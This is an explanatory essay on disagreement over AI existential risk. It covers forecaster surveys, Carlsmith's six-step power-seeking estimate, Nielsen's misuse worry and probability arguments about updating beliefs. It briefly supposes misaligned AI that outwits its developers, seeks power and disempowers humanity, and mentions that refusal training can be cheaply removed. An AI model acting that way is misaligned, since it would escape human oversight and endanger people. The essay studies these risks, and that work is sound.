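In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics thought dangers would probably become visible in time for people to respond, but they expected fewer warnings than the concerned group did. The concerned participants gave a 9 percent chance that AI would cause two deadly events of increasing size by 2030, and the skeptics gave 0.2 percent. The skeptics' two views are compatible, because people who expect little danger this decade have no reason to expect warnings of it either.

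The concerned group did not agree on what such events would mean. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 37 percent if the events happened and 23 percent if they did not. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, their median was lower if the events happened (17 percent) than if they did not (23 percent). A deadly accident would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting.

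*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is a talk about why well-informed people disagree over artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nielsen accepts that society has dealt with most new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, but he doubts that this will keep working, because institutions must adapt as fast as the technology improves and experts can miss a sudden jump. Admiral William Leahy, for example, speaking "as an expert in explosives," assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

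### How many things have to go wrong, or right?

One concerned participant in the collaboration summed up the skeptics' best argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive", and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for their own side. An outcome is *conjunctive* if it requires several things to all happen. Each additional requirement makes the outcome less likely, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on which outcome is thought to have more requirements.

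Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI lists requirements for catastrophe. He estimated how likely it was that powerful AI would become possible by 2070, that people would have strong reasons to build it, that aligned versions would be much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, that misaligned systems would seek power on a large scale, that they would succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this would be a catastrophe. Each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying them gives

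0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

All six numbers are at least 40 percent, but the result is only 5 percent. Adding just ten points to each of the first five more than doubles it, to 12 percent.

A pessimist starts from a list of requirements for safety. Suppose developers have to find a method that works, every leading company has to use it, nobody may steal a model and remove the protection, and the method has to keep working as systems improve. If each of these has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, all four will hold with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, leaving a 76 percent chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's rocket comparison also assumes that safety has many requirements.

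Both calculations can mislead. In the first, people often set the later probabilities too low because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that had outwitted its developers and was gathering power on a large scale would probably be good at outwitting the police too. The second treats every failure as fatal and leaves out backups. If some independent safeguard caught half of the failures, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 76 to 38 percent.

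Experience of alignment work could help a researcher judge some of these numbers, such as how likely a method is to keep working as systems improve. It helps much less with judging how companies will behave or whether humanity could recover.

### How much does theory count without direct evidence?

The 2023 skeptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on an argument with several steps if each step looked sound. One skeptic objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", and another compared the fears to the Y2K computer bug. The two groups also started from different observations. The skeptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their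 continents.

Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize make a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in their November 2025 essay. They complain that the book's theory can't be tested before the disaster it predicts, because it fits anything an AI might do until then. If an AI behaves badly, that supports the theory, and if it behaves well, a believer can say that the AI isn't yet capable enough to show its real aims.

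A defender can reply that people can foresee an outcome without predicting the steps toward it. Yudkowsky often uses the example of a top chess program playing an amateur, where nobody can say which moves the program will make but everyone knows it will win. The reply is partly fair, but people are sure about the chess program because they have seen such programs win thousands of games, and there is no such record for a superintelligence.

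This disagreement rests partly on another, about who has to prove their case. In a 2017 essay on what he calls *security mindset*, Yudkowsky argues that a careful engineer looks for a positive argument that a system is safe, and wants that argument to depend on as few assumptions as possible. Failing to think of a way to attack the system is not enough. By that standard, a lack of evidence that AI will turn on people does not show that it is safe. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and want evidence before moving far from that figure. To them, someone with the engineer's habits can seem reckless with probabilities, while the engineer may think they are being reckless with safety.

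Nielsen also thinks the disagreement comes from differences in how much evidence people need and how comfortable they are with simplified models. He compares it to the early dispute over whether human activity could warm the climate. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions because they believed different simple models. The science of their time could not settle the question, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

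### Danger from AI that people control

Nielsen believes that both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such groups are rare, but in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world and carried out several chemical and biological attacks. A developer can train its AI to refuse requests like this, but others can build an AI that complies, or cheaply retrain an existing one to do so.

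Nielsen says many people find an AI rebellion implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Others accept the risk and go into alignment research, which he fears makes AI more useful and so brings dangerous abilities sooner. His argument depends on whether some cheap, easily made technology could destroy humanity, and he admits that nobody knows of one yet.

If he is right, a person could consider alignment easy and still give a high p(doom). The life-cycle account can't explain such a person, because it attributes pessimism to the difficulty of alignment. Nielsen does agree with the account in one respect, since he has met many skeptics who dismiss the risk without having seriously tried to understand the best arguments for it. That may well be true of many skeptics, but the eleven who took part in 2023 had tried to understand those arguments.

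### What eighty hours of argument can't test

Ezra Karger, who helped to run both exchanges, doubts that more time would have made much difference. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he considers whether the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours and says there is no evidence that they would. Nobody has run an exchange that long, so there is no evidence that they wouldn't, either.

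Eighty hours is about two weeks of full-time work, while three years of alignment research is around 6,000 hours. More importantly, the skeptics spent their time reading, forecasting and arguing, rather than trying and failing to make an AI safe. So the two exchanges, like Field's reading experiment, can't rule out the life-cycle account.

The concerned group fits the account less well. It included AI safety researchers, who should have met more of the difficulties than the superforecasters had. Yet the group's final estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent, and even the highest was far below Yudkowsky's. Either these researchers had not yet met the difficulties that matter, or people can meet them and still reach very different estimates. The second explanation looks more likely, because Christiano, Leike and Hubinger have all spent years on alignment and also disagree.

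Years of alignment research might change a skeptic's mind about whether good behavior carries over to more capable systems, or whether researchers can learn from failures in weaker ones. But the skeptics in 2023 also gave reasons that have little to do with alignment. They thought that people in remote places would be very hard to kill, that society would react in time, and that 2100 was too soon. They couldn't learn whether they were wrong about those things from a failed attempt to align an AI.

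## If experience makes people more pessimistic, should a newcomer adopt that view at once?

Yudkowsky thinks newcomers can adopt the pessimistic view before their own attempts fail. In his 2022 essay he tells readers who suspect they are still at the hopeful stage to "update now to the view you will predictably update to later". If a researcher knows that ten years of work will make her a pessimist for good reasons, it is hard to see why she should be an optimist today. The advice rests on a theorem of probability, but the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than he suggests.

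### The averaging rule

Suppose a researcher is about to learn one of two things, A or B. Her present credence in a catastrophe then breaks down as

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe, given A) + P(B) × P(catastrophe, given B).

A person is *coherent* if her credences obey the laws of probability and she revises them only by taking in evidence. If the newcomer is coherent and learns A, she will adopt the credence she already gives to catastrophe given A, and likewise for B. So the right-hand side is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and her present credence has to equal that average. The same holds for any number of possible discoveries.

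Take a newcomer who puts the risk at 10 percent. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that alignment work will leave her at 80 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it will leave her at 5. Her expected later credence is

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 5% = 50%,

so her 10 percent is incoherent. She could move to 50 percent, or she could decide that she doesn't really expect to become a pessimist. To stay at 10 percent with the same two endpoints, she would have to give the pessimistic one a chance of only 1 in 15. The rule exposes a conflict among her beliefs without showing which of them is wrong.

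Even if she trusts her forecast completely, she should move to 50 percent, not 80. Yudkowsky's wording suggests that she should adopt the veteran's view itself, but that would be right only if she were certain to reach it. The rule also doesn't require someone who rejects the life-cycle account to change her estimate. A person at 10 percent who expects to be near 10 percent after a decade of work is coherent, even if she turns out to be mistaken.

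The same reasoning limits how often anyone should expect a large change of mind. Call her present credence *p*, and let *q* be the chance that it ever reaches some higher level *b*. Imagine that she stops the clock the first time it gets there. With probability *q* she stops at *b* or above, and otherwise her credence is at least zero, so the average is at least *q* × *b*. Since the average must equal *p*,

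q ≤ p / b.

Someone with coherent beliefs who puts the risk at 10 percent has at most a 12.5 percent chance (0.10 / 0.80) of ever reaching 80 percent, even briefly.

Suppose that 100 newcomers start with an estimate of 10 percent and 60 of them later raise it to 80 percent. If they did so because they learned more, their early estimates were badly calibrated, since people with coherent estimates would have expected no more than 12 or 13 of the group to move that far. The early estimates could still have been reasonable if a single event that each newcomer had thought unlikely raised them all together, which is possible because they all see the same new AI models. The release of ChatGPT may have done something like this to Hinton and Bengio. But Yudkowsky describes a pattern that repeats in one generation of scientists after another, and people should come to expect a change that happens that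 often.

### Estimates that go up and down

A coherent person can sometimes predict which direction her estimate will move without breaking the averaging rule. Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six-step calculation came to 5 percent, gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99 percent sure that a candidate has won an election should expect the morning paper to raise her estimate to 100 percent. The small chance of a fall to zero balances the large chance of a small rise.

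People who think a danger is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because they expect the evidence to support their view. Carlsmith treats steadily rising worry in such a person as a warning sign, but he allows an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers. In the example, a passenger is on a boat heading down a river, with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, he will pass a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is now 8 percent. He should expect that risk to rise, probably to 10 percent, after a mile, because he will probably see no sign.

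Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive, and thinks it will probably turn out fine, may be in a similar position to the boat passenger. Each year without an "AI winter" brings powerful AI closer, so her worry can rise predictably without any incoherence. But it can't rise far. The boat passenger's risk goes up by two points. If a newcomer puts the risk at 10 percent and sees a 60 percent chance that she will become more worried, her estimate in those cases can average at most about 17 percent, far below the veteran's 80 percent, even if all the other cases would reassure her completely.

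In the 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky gave his own history as an example of sound reasoning. Between 2015 and 2017 AI kept advancing faster than he had expected, and he began to fear that time was short. Then progress slowed in 2019 and 2020, and he thought there was more time. "Your estimates go up, your estimates go down," he said. He argued that someone who keeps revising in the same direction should move straight to where the trend leads. He did this when GPT-4 turned out better than he thought its basic design could be, raising his expectations for later models too so that he would not be surprised again.

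Those were estimates of how fast AI would improve. On the difficulty of alignment, he told Patel that good news had been rare for twenty years. By his own standard, so little good news over so long means that his earlier views were too hopeful. He would agree, which is why he wants others to become pessimistic now instead of going through the same years of disappointment. But a person who interprets every development as bad news would also report that good news was rare. Patel raised this possibility by comparing him to a judge at a witch trial who takes it as proof of guilt whether or not the suspect burns.

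Yudkowsky said he would have been far more hopeful if AI had grown out of the programs of 2001, whose workings people could follow. Under the averaging rule, nobody can expect evidence to raise her estimate of the risk unless she also thinks some other evidence would lower it. Yudkowsky could name evidence that would have lowered his, though it concerned a past that did not happen.

### Carlsmith's head and gut

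Carlsmith wrote his essay after noticing that people, himself included, became much more worried each time a company released a better AI model, even when they had expected the improvement. His explanation is that a person can believe something on reflection without it feeling real.

He first heard about AI risk in 2013, at something like a picnic, and laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong enough to take seriously but still couldn't picture the danger. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how to imagine an AI killing everyone, they answered "whirling knives". He felt no alarm in his gut, and for some years he took this as a sign that the argument might be weaker than it looked.

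Carlsmith now gives that sign less weight, because gut feelings are a poor guide to unfamiliar futures. A young soldier can sincerely say that he expects to watch friends die and still be unprepared when it happens. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a terminal diagnosis still feels like news. In April 2023 Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation himself. But he had learned almost nothing he didn't already expect, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

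He works through the mistake with GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a hypothetical future model. Suppose that a person is 80 percent sure it will be "scary smart". If it is, and he could see it, he would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent, and otherwise at 10. His estimate today should be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%.

But with no such system in sight, he doesn't feel the danger in his gut, and he guesses that a scary smart GPT-6 would only bring him to 20 percent. That makes his estimate today 18 percent. In principle, someone could exploit this by getting him to promise that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. He agrees because he expects the ticket to be worth only $20 to him then. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, he will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

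Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his 2021 report. He gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, which implies a risk of about 8 percent if they do. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8 percent risk would warrant. The short note in which he raised his estimate gave no reason, but this expectation appears to be much of it. Without having had an alignment project fail, he foresaw that he would be more worried later and adopted that view early, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends.

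However, Yudkowsky expects the later reaction to come from discoveries about how hard alignment is, while Carlsmith expects it to come from seeing very capable AI. Very capable AI is much easier to foresee, so seeing it provides little new information about alignment. If everyone already expected GPT-6 to be impressive, an impressive GPT-6 is weak evidence that its successors will be hostile. Carlsmith's adjustment is therefore right only if his future self would judge the danger more accurately, rather than just feel more afraid.

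### Very low and very high estimates

The bound is tightest for people with extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 1 in 5 million, though according to Carlsmith he later called this too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense. Someone who holds that figure should think the chance of ever reaching 1 percent is no more than 1 in 50,000. Carlsmith asks such a skeptic to imagine being shaken by an impressive new model and starting to feel that 1 percent is not so crazy. If a good model would be enough to do that, the skeptic should have been almost certain that no such model would appear. The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for the risk to become academically respectable. If a paper in *Nature* would bring someone above 1 percent, and she gives such a paper a 10 percent chance of appearing, she should already be above 0.1 percent.

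Someone nearly certain of doom must likewise believe that almost nothing they could learn about AI in their lifetime would make them unsure. If their estimate is 99.99 percent, like Roman Yampolskiy's, and their beliefs are coherent, they must give themselves at most a 1 percent chance of ever lowering it to 99 percent, and at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever lowering it to 50 percent.

Carlsmith warns against applying this too strictly. In a dialogue he invents, someone presses a friend for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The friend says 1 in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to 1 in 10⁴⁰, and is accused of raising his credence ten-billion-fold without evidence. But he had made up the first number under pressure and never had a settled credence. Carlsmith's own level of worry also varies from day to day, perhaps because, as Grace suggested to him, people can keep only part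 of the evidence in mind at once. He also doesn't want anyone to keep a new estimate low just to look consistent with an old one. He more than doubled his own estimate, though in 2021 he should have thought the chance of ever doing so was less than 50 percent, and he concludes that he was "just wrong".

### Drugs, Sirens and social pressure

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a person should defer to her future self. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*. On the supposition that your credence in something tomorrow will be *x*, your credence in it today should also be *x*:

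P(A, given that my later credence in A is x) = x.

The averaging rule follows from it, since a person who meets this condition for every possible *x* must now hold the average of them.

van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defended a looser version, in which a person's present opinion only has to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news and revises it overnight. If his own procedures guarantee that every possible revision will be below 20 percent, something is wrong with the evening forecast, whether or not anybody bets on it. The newcomer passes this weaker test, because 10 percent lies between 5 and 80. She would fail only if every future she considered possible left her above 10. The looser principle gives Yudkowsky much less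 to work with.

Critics answered the 1984 version with cases like that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people sure they can fly. Someone who realizes he has just taken it should expect that within the hour he will be very confident he can fly, but he should not be any more confident now. William Talbott used forgetting as his example the same year. You know what you ate last night, and the fact that you won't remember it in a year is no reason to be unsure today.

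The averaging rule doesn't cover these cases because its derivation assumed that the researcher would change her mind only by learning A or B. A man on LSQ hasn't learned anything about flying. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning, or favorable changes of belief generally, and regards its need for restrictions as well known. Carlsmith gives a similar example, the fear of flying. A nervous passenger knows that she will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate while she is still at the gate.

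A newcomer who expects alignment work to make her a pessimist has to ask which kind of change this would be. She might learn that the problem is hard. She might also spend ten years among worried colleagues and come to share their view without gaining any evidence for it. Suppose she thinks these equally likely. If the change would come from learning, she should be at 50 percent now, and if it would come only from pressure, she should stay at 10. Giving the expected later view half weight yields

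0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

The result depends heavily on both judgments. The table shows what estimate a newcomer now at 10 percent should hold if she expects to end at either 80 percent or 5 percent.

| Her chance of ending at 80% | If she gives the later view full weight | If she gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 40% | 35% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 80% | 45% |

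A newcomer who follows Yudkowsky's advice to become a veteran right away would adopt the 80 percent estimate in the bottom row. To do that, they must be certain where the work would lead them and completely trust the process that would lead them there.

### People who expect to become calmer

The same argument applies to someone who expects to become less pessimistic. Suppose she puts the risk at 40 percent, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that familiarity with AI will lower her estimate to 10 percent and a 30 percent chance that it will raise it to 60. Her expected later estimate is 25 percent, and if familiarity means learning, that should be her estimate today. Similarly, a biologist in 1974 who had foreseen what her field would learn about recombinant DNA would have been right to worry less immediately.

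Carlsmith accepts this. If he looks at a future AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he wants that to count as evidence against his present fear, not as a sign that his future self has become complacent. He remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would let experiments increase their concern but only theoretical arguments reduce it, and he replies that this is "not how it works". Yudkowsky jokingly did something similar. When Patel began to give his second reason for hope, Yudkowsky said "Wrong" before hearing it, and explained that he was "jumping ahead to the predictable update at the end".

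People can also become calmer for reasons other than learning, because they get used to AI quickly. Carlsmith suggests that when a machine does something that once sounded alarming, and the person watching sees that her daily life is the same as before, she may decide that this can't be the thing she was afraid of. She would then have changed her mind out of habit rather than because of something she learned, much as if she had taken the drug.

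Averaging a researcher's expected future opinions can also mislead, because the average includes only the futures she survives. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe that would kill her without warning in the next ten years, and expects to be much calmer if the ten years pass quietly. She will then be calmer in every future she survives, but this gives her no reason to relax now, because the average leaves out the futures in which the catastrophe happens. Yudkowsky's argument has the same feature, since he expects the decisive evidence to be a catastrophe that kills the people who would learn from it. A newcomer should therefore ask what she would believe if she knew more, which may differ from what she will believe in ten years.

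A newcomer can run one check on herself without any survey data. Suppose she expects to put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 50 percent after ten years in a safety organization, but at 5 percent after ten years on a team that makes AI more capable. Her choice of job makes almost no difference to whether AI destroys humanity. The averaging rule applies whichever evidence she collects, so if she is coherent, both figures should equal her present credence. If they don't match, she expects at least one of the workplaces to change her mind in some way other than by informing her. She can't tell which one from this check, but she shouldn't give full weight to both of those future estimates.

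She could also replace the invented endpoints with real ones. The 59 specialists polled in February 2026 gave a mean estimate of 34 percent. If the newcomer expects to end up like one of them, picked at random, she should move from 10 percent to 34, or to 22 if she gives the later view half weight. But their answers may only reflect who becomes a specialist, rather than how the work changes people's opinions. She might still defer to them as experts, but that would not depend on a forecast of her own later view.

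A newcomer should change her estimate on Yudkowsky's advice only if she has evidence that people who start with views like hers tend to become more pessimistic, and that they do so because of what they learn. The repeated surveys show no clear rise in pessimism among specialists, and the researchers who did become more worried mostly cited the speed of AI progress, which she can already see for herself.
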